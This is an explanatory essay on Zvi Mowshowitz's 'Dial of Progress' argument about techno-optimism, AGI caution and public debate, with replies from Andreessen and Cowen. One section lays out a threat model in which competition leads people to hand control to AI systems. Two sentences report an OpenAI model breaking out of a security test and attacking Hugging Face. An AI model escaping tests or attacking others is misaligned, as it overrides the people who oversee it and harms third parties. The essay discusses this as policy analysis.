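# Zvi Mowshowitz's "The Dial of Progress": being pro-technology while cautious about AGI

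## What the post says and what prompted it

The American writer Zvi Mowshowitz published the essay "The Dial of Progress" in mid-June 2023. He writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, where he covered the Covid-19 pandemic weekly before turning mostly to AI. He wants faster progress in housing, energy, medicine and most other things, but he also thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the full range of human intellectual work, may well kill everyone. In the essay he tries to explain why other supporters of progress, whose judgement he respects, were dismissing that danger.

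A one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, prompted the post. Published on 30 May 2023, it called for the world to treat extinction risk from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction risk here means the chance that advanced AI leads to the death or permanent replacement of humanity. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement. Within two weeks, two well-known techno-optimists had published dismissive pieces. Techno-optimists hold that technology and growth do far more good than harm and that restricting them is usually the greater danger. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who writes for the blog Marginal Revolution, responded directly to the statement. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, disputed the supposed dangers of AI in general.

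Mowshowitz found the arguments in both pieces "bizarrely poor", but he also thought both men were highly intelligent and was confident that they meant well. He could not easily reconcile these opinions, so he looked for a belief that would make writing such pieces reasonable.

### The theory, step by step

The image comes from a line by Isaac Asimov that Mowshowitz sets at the head of the essay: science is a single light, so whoever makes it brighter in one place makes it brighter in all. Mowshowitz asks what would follow if progress in general had a single knob too. (The name is also a joke on that summer's Indiana Jones film, *The Dial of Destiny*.)

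Mowshowitz's dial measures how freely people can build, sell and experiment without permission from officials or anyone else who holds a veto. Turning it up is Yay Progress and turning it down is Boo Progress. He acknowledges that turning it up leads to accidents, lost jobs and a life that is harder to understand. Turning it down prevents some of those accidents and makes existing jobs last longer, but the economy stops growing and nobody learns what they missed. He writes that inequality might rise with the dial up, and might fall or rise with it down.

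The one-dial theory is the claim that public debate cannot hold separate positions on separate technologies, so that every argument moves this one general setting. Laid out in order, with the advice that follows from it, it goes like this:

1. Through a great many small decisions, society sets how much people may do without permission. AI, energy and housing all share the setting.
2. Public debate cannot carry exceptions. A speaker can push up or push down, and listeners discard the rest.
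3. Listeners therefore hear a call for a narrow measure on AI, meaning a rule or programme aimed only at the most dangerous development, as Boo Progress.
4. The rules that result miss the extinction risk. They favour insiders and restrict what Mowshowitz calls mundane utility, the everyday usefulness of AI, and because the dial has gone down they do harm in every other field as well.
5. So a friend of progress should cheer for progress in public, judge each public argument by what it does to the dial, and leave AI safety to private channels.

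A believer in the one-dial theory can accept that AI is dangerous and agree that the best policy would be progress nearly everywhere, with a careful exception to guard against extinction, but thinks that policy isn't available. Mowshowitz includes this concession in the theory: "Progress is no use if you are dead." The theory might therefore explain the dismissive pieces, since someone worried about AI, or at least open to worry, could still have written them.

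The argument depends mostly on step 2. If public debate could allow even one exception, for something as unusual as human extinction, a supporter of progress could ask for it openly and step 3 would fail. Step 4 is partly independent, because many people expect regulators to botch AI rules and hand the market to the largest companies without having any view on how many positions a public debate can allow.

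The theory allows for nuance through the private channels in step 5. Mowshowitz notes that Cowen had supported private technical work on AI safety, and he imagines people in national security or high in government quietly changing their minds. He likens this to "secret congress", a nickname for the observation that American legislators reach deals more easily on bills that get little public attention.

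Step 5 also makes bad arguments acceptable, because if only the direction of the push counts, a poor argument that pushes the dial up is worth more than a sound one that pushes it down. This habit is usually called treating arguments as soldiers, which means judging them by which side they help rather than by whether they are true. Mowshowitz lists the symptoms he had been seeing, including name-calling, repeating claims after others had refuted them, and demanding rigour only from the other side. He says he can sympathise with people who argue this way for a cause they think vital, but he asks everyone to stop.

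### Why one restriction might lead to another

A push to restrict AI could lead to restrictions on housing or energy in two ways. Listeners might mistake a narrow request for a general one, which is the subject of most of the essay. A restriction might also make the next one easier to pass, even if everyone understood the first request. Mowshowitz explained this second effect, spillover, two weeks later in a conversation with the economist Russ Roberts, host of the podcast EconTalk. They recorded the episode, *Zvi Mowshowitz on AI and the Dial of Progress* (2023), on 27 June, and it came out on 7 August.

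In his account, each permission requirement strengthens the case for the next. As a hypothetical example, once a developer needs approval to build a block of flats, requiring approval for a power line sounds less strange, and then so does requiring it for training a large AI model. The effect can also spread from AI to everything else, which is what a techno-optimist would fear in 2023.

Spillover also helps explain why the fight is over AI. People who think this way believe the permission-givers have already won in housing, energy and much else, and they see AI as the last open field. Mowshowitz writes that they are "fighting an overall losing battle" and have turned to AI as their "last best hope no matter the risks". People who have given up on cheap housing and new reactors may defend AI harder than its merits alone would justify, because they would have nothing left if they lost there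 too. If Mowshowitz is right, techno-optimists will resist caution most stubbornly in the field where he thinks it is most needed.

### The Covid parallel

Mowshowitz's main evidence that debate behaves like a dial comes from the pandemic. He writes that the sensible course was to take each proposed measure separately, estimate its physical effects, weigh them against the drawbacks and adjust as information came in. Instead, the debate was mostly a fight between two camps. One always wanted more measures (he calls it "Boo Covid") and the other wanted a return to normal ("Yay Covid", or as its members would have put it, "Yay Freedom"). He reproduces, as an example, a Twitter exchange from 31 March 2020 between Cowen and Robin Hanson, another economist at George Mason.

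Hanson had been arguing for deliberate infection since February. In *Consider Controlled Infection* he reasoned that the authorities could do little to slow the virus but could choose who caught it and when, perhaps by taking groups to isolated places. By the end of March he had a stronger reason. With other viruses, a low first dose had cut death rates by a factor of 3 to 30, and he made the case for doing the same with Covid in *Variolation (+ Isolation) May Cut Covid19 Deaths 3-30X*. Doctors once used variolation against smallpox, giving patients a small dose of the live virus to spare them a worse case later. Hanson wanted a quick trial on 1,000 volunteers, and then "Hero Hotels", where people, preferably young and healthy, would catch a low dose and stay until they recovered. He called it a Plan B, in case most people were going to catch the virus anyway.

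Mowshowitz knew the scheme well, having debated it with Hanson online two days before the exchange. Yet his one-line summary in 2023 describes a proposal to infect the young deliberately to minimise total harm. It omits the low dose, the isolation and the volunteers, and this omission slightly supports the theory.

Hanson and Cowen argued about those same features. Cowen had attached Hanson's name to the light Dutch lockdown, under which many people would catch the virus at a controlled pace. Hanson protested that he had argued only for local infection combined with isolation. Cowen changed the wording but held that Hanson's plan would in practice amount to the Dutch one, because everything passes through politics and "it is not a technocracy where you are in charge". Hanson asked whether merely allowing small groups to do this would lead governments to let the pandemic run wild. Cowen replied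 that leaders could send only "a very blunt set of messages", and fairly universal ones, and confirmed when Hanson asked that he meant yes.

About a week later, Cowen set out his objections at length in *Why I do not favor variolation for Covid-19* (2020). Only the fifth of its eight numbered points is about messages. Cowen argues there that a president cannot tell everyone to hide from the virus, announce a plan to expose the young, and expect a coherent response. Most of the other points are practical: medical staff were scarce, there was nowhere to put contagious volunteers and no system for monitoring them, and even the National Basketball Association, with its own doctors and a lot of money at stake, was not opening a Hero Hotel for its players. Cowen returned to his Twitter argument once, writing that the practical version of Hanson's plan was to tell the police to ignore soccer games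 in the park, but he recommended neither that nor the plan itself.

Hanson replied the next day in *Reply to Cowen On Variolation*. He pointed out that young people who mix freely get neither a guaranteed low dose nor isolation, so the soccer game lacks everything that was supposed to make variolation work. He was also scornful of Cowen's claim about blunt messages. If Cowen were right, people could do only the few things that politicians had recently found the time and courage to praise. Hanson called this "just a crazy standard" and said Cowen had given no argument for it.

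The exchange is good evidence that Cowen held something like step 2 three years before the quarrel over AI, but weaker evidence for the whole theory. Cowen was talking about what leaders can communicate in an emergency, which is a much narrower claim than one that covers housing, energy and AI together. He was also using it to argue against a freedom. Hanson wanted permission for volunteers, which counts as a push upward on the dial of progress, and Cowen expected the exception to lead to recklessness. So anyone, not only the friends of progress, can oppose a request for special treatment, whether for more liberty or less, by arguing that debate cannot sustain exceptions.

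Mowshowitz also treats the pandemic as an imperfect example of the dial. He writes that policy grew more sensible over time on masks, surfaces, outdoor versus indoor activity, and especially dangerous activities such as singing. A single dial cannot produce that pattern, because someone who stops scrubbing groceries and worries more about indoor air is doing less about one risk and more about another. Mowshowitz credits the improvement to people who kept saying that they supported the sensible version of a measure and opposed the dumb version. Without them, he thinks, nobody in charge would have had a reason to pick the sensible one.

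If he is right about that, step 2 is partly self-fulfilling, because people who believe that public debate can't handle exceptions stop asking for them, which makes exceptions rarer. One commenter on the essay went further and blamed elites on both sides for assuming that the public could follow only one message and simplifying theirs until it was wrong. In the commenter's example, elites reduced a mask shortage to "masks don't work" and later reduced incomplete evidence to "masks work".

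The essay also gives a harder version of the parallel, which hurts Mowshowitz's own side. Suppose somebody had found strong evidence mid-pandemic that Covid had a 50% chance of mutating into an extinction risk unless the world suppressed it. Slightly harsher lockdowns would barely have helped. The world would have needed both a very bold research project and real suppression, and politicians were nowhere near willing to discuss either. Joining the "Boo Covid" camp would probably have brought more of the ordinary restrictions without the research and suppression that were needed. Mowshowitz's only answer to what that person should have done is "Good question."

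### What Mowshowitz accepts and what he is guessing

Mowshowitz finds the single-dial model "incomplete" and wishes for higher standards of argument, but he agrees that "in practice this single Dial of Progress somewhat exists". Later he says more bluntly that society mostly lacks separate dials for good and bad things, and that "in practice, there's one dial". He immediately adds that he does not think it is quite that simple, though the model has a lot of truth in it. In effect, he accepts step 2 as a strong tendency with real exceptions, including the Covid ones.

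He disagrees with the theory only at step 5, and only partly. He too would cheer for progress, and he says that if somebody gave him the dial he would turn it up. But he will not use bad arguments to promote progress, partly on principle and partly because he thinks any way of surviving AGI will depend on carefully made solutions, which people who have stopped caring about details will not find.

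The essay makes a claim about how debate works and also guesses at the motives of Cowen and Andreessen, and readers tend to confuse the two. The first claim is that arguments over AI, housing and energy all move one general setting. The second is that both men privately believe this and wrote as they did because of it. Either could be true without the other. Debate might behave like a dial even if both men simply believed what they published, or they might be acting on a mistaken theory of debate.

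The evidence for the claim about motives is thin. The evidence about Cowen comes from the 2020 exchange and is mixed. When he thought blunt messages were the trouble with Hanson's plan, he said so publicly, in a list with seven other objections, which someone hiding his real reason would not do. The essay has nothing comparable for Andreessen. Some of the newsletter's readers thought ordinary motivated reasoning was a better explanation, in which a writer settles on the conclusion first and finds the arguments afterwards. Mowshowitz presents his account as a theory and says that if it is wrong, he wants to know what is really going on. Cowen has since denied that it describes him, which counts against the claim about motives but not the claim about debate. Mowshowitz still needed the theory, because the bargains in the last part of his essay are offers to people who would recognise themselves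 in it.

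## The case for backing technology while restraining AGI

Mowshowitz says that if somebody handed him the dial, he would "crank that sucker as high as it can go", and since there is only one dial, AI would speed up along with everything else. He allows that some setting would be too high even for him, but doesn't expect the dial to reach it. He asks whether this would get everyone killed and answers, "Well, maybe." He thinks that in some futures it would kill everyone sooner than caution would have, but that in enough others it would do no such harm, or would even help, so he would take the gamble without hesitating.

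Mowshowitz thinks AGI may well kill everyone, but he backs technology in general because he expects prosperity to help people make better decisions about AI. They would have time to think and experiment, fight less over resources because there would be more to share, and feel freer to speak up when something looked wrong. He also argues that people need something to protect before they will make sacrifices for the future, and that too many people now lack it. He expects turning up the dial of progress to help most in fields where building more is plainly right. AI developers needed few permissions in 2023, so abolishing permission requirements would have helped them less than it helped a housebuilder or a reactor company.

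Mowshowitz then imagines two dials, one for AI capabilities and one for everything else. He thinks that if the second could go up to 11, there would be less pressure to keep the first at 10, and people, including Cowen and Andreessen, would be much more willing to suggest caution. If techno-optimists defend AI so hard because they have lost everywhere else, they should defend it less hard once they win somewhere else.

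The weak point is timing, since new housing rules take years to produce homes and reactors take longer, while AI changes from month to month. One commenter on the essay expected the decisive changes in AI within a decade or two and saw no sense in cheering for progress on AGI in the meantime. Faster progress elsewhere can also speed up AI directly, because data centres need cheap electricity and easy building permits. The thought experiment is therefore most convincing to someone who, unlike Mowshowitz, expects AGI to be slow in coming.

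### Why AGI is the exception

Mowshowitz would prefer many dials to one. With many, he would build more houses and solar panels while considering restraint on chemical weapons and on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. So AGI is not his only exception to a general enthusiasm for technology, but it is the largest. In his writing and interviews of 2026, people could lose control without any AI system rebelling, because competition pushes them to hand it over. Step by step, the argument goes roughly like this:

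1. New technology deserves a presumption in its favour. It causes accidents and costs some people their jobs, but the gains are larger, and people remain in charge and can correct mistakes.
2. Developers are on course to build AI systems that do nearly everything better than people can, within the lifetimes of people now alive.
3. People will give these systems goals and hand over control to them, because whoever does so gets better results.
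4. Competition removes the cautious. A company or country that keeps humans making the decisions loses to one that doesn't.
5. Control therefore passes to AI systems without anyone having chosen that outcome, and people can no longer correct what goes wrong.
6. So the presumption in premise 1 does not cover AGI, and its development calls for restraint that other technology does not.

Mowshowitz argued in August 2026, in the *Pick Your Poison* episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that even perfectly obedient AI would not stop this. The host reported that the researcher David Dalrymple had cut his estimate of the chance of catastrophe from around 70% to under 5%, because he thought newer training methods were making models good. Mowshowitz answered that a 95% chance of well-behaved AI means the risk is at least 5% and could be far higher, because superintelligent systems that do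 exactly what their owners mean would still compete for resources, and humans would lose.

A techno-optimist would usually reject premise 2. Mowshowitz argues in *The Three AI Pills*, also from August 2026, that sincere disagreements about AI are mostly about what it will become able to do. He thinks it is unreasonable to deny that AI will soon do much more than it does now, but reasonable, though wrong, to think it will stop well short of doing nearly everything better than people. Those who hold the latter view expect bottlenecks because chips are scarce, experiments take time, and extra intelligence may stop helping at some point. If they are right, people stay in charge and the usual presumption still holds.

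Mowshowitz's example is Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, who wrote that with "even moderate prudence" things would probably go extraordinarily well. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz concedes that if Ball is right about superintelligence, modest prudence would put humanity in a strong position, but he doubts that humanity will be even that prudent.

A techno-optimist can accept every premise about capability and still reject the conclusion that AGI should be restrained. Robin Hanson expects machines to replace biological humans, but he regards those machines as our descendants and thinks the alternative is worse. The argument therefore also depends on the premise that this replacement would be a disaster, which Mowshowitz openly holds. When Hanson remarked in 2026 that many people dislike worlds of Darwinian selection, Mowshowitz replied that he was one of them.

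Other opponents might share the fear but object to the remedy, since somebody would need the power to restrain AGI. Mowshowitz told The Cognitive Revolution that if power over AI is concentrated, a small group makes the decisions for everyone, while if it isn't, nobody makes them and competition leads people to hand more and more of civilisation to the machines. "All of them sound terrifying," he said of the options. He thinks people tend to guard against whichever danger they understand. Supporters of progress have spent years watching officials block houses and power lines, so they probably guard against concentrated power.

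### Accuracy when opponents have abandoned it

Mowshowitz wants a narrow measure on AI, one that catches a few dangerous training runs and leaves everything else alone. Designing it requires accurate beliefs about which runs are dangerous and how companies would evade it. If those beliefs are wrong, the measure will probably burden ordinary uses and miss the danger. He therefore objects to treating arguments as soldiers, even when the other side does it. "Life isn't fair. Be better," he writes, addressing even people who already argue carefully.

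Mowshowitz has had to apply this to himself. In *Repeal the Jones Act of 1920*, he attacked the law that allows only American-built, American-flagged ships to carry goods between American ports. He cited an estimate that repeal would have made East Coast petrol $0.63 a barrel cheaper, but treated the saving as $0.63 a gallon. A barrel holds 42 gallons, so the real saving was a few cents a gallon at most. When readers noticed, he acknowledged the mistake. The same estimate still had consumers gaining $769 million a year and producers losing $367 million, so the case for repeal held without the per-gallon figure, which had been its most striking number.

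Mowshowitz says he has mostly stopped mentioning the more exotic things a superintelligence might do, such as building self-replicating nanoscale machines, because opponents seize on such claims to dismiss everything else. He still thinks many of them rather likely. He compares the problem to James Bond, who may or may not have a new gadget but certainly has a gun, so Mowshowitz argues "as if all he has is the gun". Choosing arguments by their effect on listeners is uncomfortably close to what he criticises. The difference is that he believes the arguments he does use and tells his readers what he has left out.

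### The four bargains

Mowshowitz thinks that he and those who believe in a single dial of progress each see the other side as cheating. He sees them using obvious nonsense to dismiss an attempt to keep everyone alive, while they see a supporter of progress who pushes the dial down even though he knows better. Since both sides want progress and neither wants to die, he proposes some trades.

The easiest option is a frank conversation about whether the theory is true, what effects different measures would have, and what evidence would change anyone's mind. Techno-optimists would have to stop presenting arguments they use for effect as their real reasons. People worried about AI would have to consider that their own campaigning might do harm. Mowshowitz argues that the conversation is safe either way: if debate is a dial, most people will ignore a subtle discussion of it, and if it isn't, everyone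 needs to find that out. But he underrates how much this would hurt the techno-optimists. Admitting that they had argued for effect would not be subtle, and their opponents would repeat the admission for years.

Under another bargain, people worried about AI would give up mass public pressure on politicians. They would still try to persuade experts openly, but outside the mainstream, and would focus on targeted work with AI companies and government officials. In return, techno-optimists would drop their blanket opposition and use some of their influence to promote safety, and they might privately support the targeted work.

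Neither side could easily check that the other was keeping to this, because the help would be private. Nor can anyone promise that there will be no mass campaign. As one commenter on the essay noted, AI is frightening enough that a movement to shut it down may appear whether or not specialists want one, and it may be stupider without them. Mowshowitz himself was soon defending public protest. In *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents, and the biggest AI updates*, an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin (2024) asked him about Pause AI, which campaigns to halt frontier development. Mowshowitz was glad some people made this their strategy, saying "Someone should be picketing with signs sometimes," but he thought most people who shared his worries probably shouldn't adopt it, and he had not joined the group himself.

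In the third bargain, the worried side would give up its main demand, that AI development slow down, in return for much more spending on safety. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history and philosophy of progress, had called for "solutionism", which means admitting that the problem is real and solving it while continuing to move forward. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had suggested that for every dollar developers spend on making AI more capable, they should spend a similar amount on making sure it doesn't kill us. Mowshowitz would accept a shift in this direction, though it would be very expensive for developers and their supporters. He admits that equal effort far exceeds what even Anthropic was spending, but argues that humans devote most of their resources to civilising one another, and sees no reason why civilising machines should take less.

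However, matching capabilities spending with equal safety spending would slow capabilities work if the budget is fixed. A company that had been spending a twentieth of its money on safety would have to cut its capabilities work almost in half unless it found new money. Safety effort is far from equal in the area that now worries Mowshowitz most, AI systems that improve their successors. In a comment that Mowshowitz endorsed in August 2026, Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation estimated that about 20 of OpenAI's more than 1,000 people were working on aligning and controlling such systems.

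Under the last bargain, both sides would spend more time on other subjects. People worried about extinction would argue for housing, transport, energy, immigration and science, and for the everyday benefits of AI, using only true arguments. Techno-optimists would turn to the same causes and stop attacking concern about extinction. Cowen had said in a lecture that he was tired of talking about extinction risk, so Mowshowitz suggests that he politely decline to discuss it in public. The worried side would lose time and attention that it thinks AI urgently needs, and the optimists would give up their public say on the technology they care about most. This is the easiest of the four bargains to begin alone, because arguing for more houses is worth doing even if nobody reciprocates.

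### Direction as well as speed

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, reached a similar combination of views five months later in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023). He was responding to a manifesto that Andreessen had published the month before, and he shares much of its enthusiasm. Both world wars are visible in his chart of life expectancy over the past century, but the gains from food, sanitation and medicine far outweigh their effect. He thinks delaying technology by even a decade does immense harm.

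But Buterin argues that direction matters as well as speed. Some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, some reduce the dangers that others create, and the pursuit of profit won't automatically favour these. In his three pictures of the disagreement, opponents of technology see safety behind and dystopia ahead, accelerationists see danger behind and utopia ahead, and he sees danger behind and several paths ahead, some good and some bad. He calls his programme "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, though the d can also stand for decentralised or differential. He would speed up work on protection against threats such as disease and computer attacks, and he treats AI as a technology that needs unusual care.

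Mowshowitz wouldn't object to the picture, since he also wishes there were many dials. His question is whether public debate can convey a message like Buterin's without reducing it to "more" or "less", and Buterin's argument about which technologies deserve support doesn't settle that. The name might help, because it gives people something short to cheer for other than "more". At least some of the frank conversation Mowshowitz wanted was possible, since Buterin thanks people from both camps for comments on his draft. They include Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is deeply pessimistic about AI, and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm.

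Buterin and Mowshowitz have different worries about power. Buterin ran polls on three platforms asking whether, if a technology were too dangerous for everyone to have, people would prefer a monopoly or a ten-year delay. Large majorities chose delay, whoever the monopolist was. Buterin's programme includes decentralisation, but Mowshowitz fears that if power is spread widely, nobody will be able to stop the competition in premise 4.

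### What Mowshowitz supports now

Mowshowitz has kept working for growth outside AI, mostly through Balsa Research, a small nonprofit where he sets strategy and Jennifer Chen runs the organisation. Its main target is the Jones Act. In February 2025, Balsa learned that the US Trade Representative was proposing similar requirements for 20% of American exports (Balsa Research, *Springtime in DC*, 2025). Fewer than a hundred oceangoing ships qualified, and the rule probably needed closer to a thousand. The country had only four shipyards able to build large ships, which took an average of 52 months each to build. Balsa took time away from the Jones Act to fight the plan, which Mowshowitz says came "remarkably close to happening" (*Balsa Update Springtime in DC*, 2025).

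President Trump waived the Jones Act for 60 days in March 2026, just after the Strait of Hormuz effectively closed, and the government later added another 90 days, according to the Cato Institute's *Defenders of the Jones Act Have Lost* (2026). The waiver was the longest and broadest since 1950, and was unconnected with any bargain over AI. Mowshowitz's attention has meanwhile moved towards AI. He says in *Monthly Roundup #48* (2026), his November collection of non-AI news, that it is shorter than usual because he and most of the people he follows are busy with AI.

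Mowshowitz remains enthusiastic about existing AI. He thinks current systems would change the world mostly for the better even if progress stopped today, and he uses one to check his finished posts. But he wants much more done about future AI. In *The Three AI Pills*, he lists measures he considers cheap and obviously worthwhile, including far more alignment research, outside audits, safety tests of unreleased models, and better enforcement of limits on chip exports. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he opposed laws dictating how companies train AI, because governments would be too slow to repeal a bad one. Instead, he would make developers strictly liable when their systems do something that would be a crime if a person did it intentionally. He would also let AI companies make safety agreements without fear of competition law.

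Mowshowitz has moved further toward slowing AI development. In 2024 he told Wiblin that he would feel better with a "pause button" under construction, even if nobody intended to use it soon. In the summer of 2026 the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for roughly that, the ability to control the speed of AI development later. In August, after an OpenAI model had broken out of a security test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Mowshowitz wrote that he did not think a full pause was warranted yet, "but that could quickly change". He is most interested in requiring safety cases, in which a developer has to show why a system is safe. He also likes the idea of a minimum share of computing power for safety work, which would turn the third bargain into a requirement, but he warns that it will be hard to define what counts.

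Mowshowitz has also named two developments that would make him support a global pause. One is large-scale automation of AI research, with systems improving their successors in ever shorter cycles. The other is a biological or computer threat that defenders can't beat by getting the better model first. He told The Cognitive Revolution that pacing would have to limit training runs and the computing power available to unreleased models, because delaying public releases might only widen the gap between what companies have and what the world can see. He still wants people to cheer for progress, but he wants them to give reasons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for AI law that included a speed limit on self-improvement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei feels obliged to open with AI's great potential and asserts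 more than he argues that it will turn out well.

In 2023 Mowshowitz was willing to stop calling for a slowdown as part of a deal, but by 2026 he was discussing how to impose one. He still thinks there is room for agreement, because most people who signed the letter want AI to advance at least as fast as the letter's opponents do, and only want to avoid something far faster. He says that if somebody in 2020 had offered you AI models three months behind the best available in return for a much lower risk of catastrophe, you would have accepted at once, since you would get the same future three months late. Only someone who expects explosive progress would lose much by waiting, and such progress is the reason for caution in the first place. A techno-optimist could reply that the delay may grow beyond three months, or may not reduce the risk much.

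His explanation of the disagreement has also changed, and this change matters more for the bargains. In 2023 he guessed that his opponents might share his fears but hide them for strategic reasons, which would give them something to trade. In 2026 he thinks most sincere opponents expect less from AI and so have no hidden worry to act on. A promise to campaign for housing gives them little reason to accept limits on AI unless Mowshowitz first persuades them to expect more from it.

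## How techno-optimists and other critics answered

Marc Andreessen co-created an early web browser and now invests in technology companies through his firm, Andreessen Horowitz. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he calls developing AI a moral obligation. He argues that smarter people do better at almost everything and that human intelligence built science, medicine and the modern economy, so a technology that gives everyone more intelligence should improve nearly everything. He expects AI to give children patient tutors, give scientists tireless collaborators, and help generals make fewer mistakes that get soldiers killed.

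Andreessen then takes up five common fears. On jobs, he uses the standard economic argument that when a machine makes something cheaper, customers spend the money they save on other things, which somebody has to make. Workers with better tools also produce more, so employers bid up their wages. He argues that even if machines did all the work people do now, prices would fall almost to zero and the new demand would create industries that employed both people and AI. He expects the gains to spread, because the owner of a technology earns most by selling it to everybody. The one fear he shares is that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will use AI. He says he knows of no proposed misuse that isn't already a crime, and he wants defenders to use AI too.

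He calls the fear that AI will kill everyone a "category error". He argues that animals evolved a drive to survive, but AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. In his view, it wants nothing and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He also complains that the people who fear it offer no testable hypothesis.

The demand for a test is reasonable, but the toaster argument is weak. Mowshowitz's argument about competition doesn't require AI systems to be alive, and the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face was also only code. Even Alan Jacobs, who published an annotated copy of the essay and sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, thought Andreessen had called people names instead of answering the question.

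### Arguments about the effects of caution

A believer in the one-dial theory would care less about AI itself than about the effects of calls for caution, which Andreessen also addresses. He divides reformers into "Baptists", who sincerely want to prevent a disaster, and "Bootleggers", who stand to profit from the new rules. The names come from Prohibition, when preachers wanted to ban alcohol and smugglers got rich from the ban. Andreessen thinks the Bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Supporters said it would solve the problem of banks that were too big to fail, but the same banks grew much larger after it passed. He expects AI rules to protect a few big companies from start-ups and open-source developers in the same way.

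That matches step 4 of the one-dial theory, but anyone who distrusts regulators could say it. Andreessen gets closer to spillover when he writes about speech. "The slippery slope is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability," he says of rules for social media, and he thinks campaigners are now bringing the same demands to AI. But his slope runs only from social media to AI, and he doesn't extend it to housing or power stations. His purpose was certainly political. According to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023), he told the writer Ben Thompson that a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington.

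Tyler Cowen wrote about almost nothing except effects. Cowen, in *What the AI ‘extinction’ warning gets wrong*, a Bloomberg column from the week of the Center for AI Safety's statement, spends a single clause on whether AI threatens extinction ("and I do not"). The rest predicts how the statement will go down:

- Talk of extinction will hand AI to the national security establishment. Its priority is to beat foreign rivals, so it will insist on American superiority and push ordinary regulators aside.
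- Many signatories build AI, so people will ask why they don't just stop. They have a good answer, but "if you are explaining, you are losing".
- The best-known names cluster on the West Coast, with others in Toronto and Britain. A congressional aide would wonder where the community bankers and car dealers are, and might take the whole thing for a left-wing project.
- The statement recommends no policies, whereas scientists who saw an asteroid coming would presumably say how to deflect it.
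- It compares AI to pandemics, for which the United States remained unprepared after more than a million deaths, and to nuclear war, which was hardly a major political issue.

Mowshowitz could fairly cite this column as an example of judging a statement by its reception. But its main argument contradicts the one-dial theory. According to the theory, talk of extinction turns the dial down, while Cowen says it will speed AI up. He also agrees that American dominance is necessary. Someone who held those views and wanted faster AI regardless of the consequences should have welcomed the statement.

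Much of the column reads more like advice to a campaign that is bad at politics. One commenter on Mowshowitz's essay thought Cowen intended it that way, because he wanted to get people discussing AI risk without looking like a doomer himself, and hoped to push the worried side towards better arguments. Mowshowitz doubted this because he thought the suggestions made no sense as advice, especially the one about car dealers. But he said Cowen gives some of this advice more directly in person, where it is far more helpful. Cowen's public and private remarks therefore differ somewhat, which fits the theory, though most people are franker in private.

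*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which Andreessen published four months after Mowshowitz's essay, is the text that best fits the theory. It describes a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology that has lasted six decades under many names. Those names include existential risk, sustainability, tech ethics, risk management and the precautionary principle (holding back a technology until it is known to be safe). Andreessen says the precautionary principle was invented to stop civilian nuclear power, and he expects the ideas that in effect outlawed nuclear fission to be used against fusion. He also writes that people will die if AI is slowed, and that deaths AI would have prevented are "a form of murder".

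Andreessen's manifesto treats caution about AI, energy and business as one thing. But Mowshowitz's imagined techno-optimist privately wants an exception for extinction risk and thinks debate can't accommodate one. In the manifesto, Andreessen wants no exception, because he considers existential risk another bad idea from the same source. The manifesto is good evidence that some influential people think in terms of a single dial, but it gives little support to the idea that they privately worry about extinction.

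Andreessen's manifesto also drew complaints from people who like technology. James Pethokoukis, in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, found nothing in it to disagree with. But Techdirt's *New Year's Message* (2023), written from a tech optimist's position, objected that Andreessen treats anyone who looks for a better approach as an enemy of progress, and argued that this attitude limits growth. If Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) is right, cheering as loudly as possible can turn the dial down, and step 5 of the theory is bad advice even for people who accept the other four.

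### What Cowen and Andreessen have said since

Andreessen's position has hardly changed. In August 2025 he was still describing AI as code and comparing worries about it to the old dispute over nuclear power, in *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025). On January 1, 2026, his firm re-released the podcast episode in which he and Horowitz discuss the manifesto. He does not fit easily with Mowshowitz's newer view that sincere opponents mostly expect less from AI. He expects a great deal from AI but denies that it could have aims of its own. In the manifesto he foresees an "intelligence takeoff", and in the 2023 essay he considers machines that do all human work.

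Cowen fits the newer view much better. In a January 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that AI won't produce explosive economic growth because human bottlenecks will hold it back. He made a similar argument in an interview with the founder of Sana, an AI company, saying that adoption may limit AI more than intelligence does, so everything will change, but not all at once. This is a claim about the world, and it partly answers Mowshowitz. If hospitals, courts and ministries take decades to hand over decisions to AI, people have longer to notice mistakes. The argument applies less to a danger that comes from inside an AI company, where adoption is fast.

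### Direct replies

Mowshowitz told EconTalk that Cowen denied doing what the essay describes, and that he had seen no reaction from Andreessen. Cowen's denial is hard to weigh because anyone following step 5 would deny it in public. But if believers in the theory dismiss the denial for that reason, nothing Cowen says could count against the theory. His record is more useful. In 2023 he rejected extinction risk in a single clause, and in 2025 he was giving substantive reasons for expecting slower change. It therefore seems more likely that he means what he says than that he chooses his words for their effect on the dial.

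The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel rebutted Andreessen's arguments point by point without speculating about his motives. By Mowshowitz's account, Andreessen then blocked Patel on Twitter. This doesn't prove that Andreessen had no interest in whether his arguments were sound, because he has blocked people for other reasons. He blocked Jack Dorsey, Twitter's co-founder, after Dorsey criticised the venture capital industry, as Thier (2021) reported in *Marc Andreessen blocks Jack Dorsey after Web3 spat with Elon Musk*.

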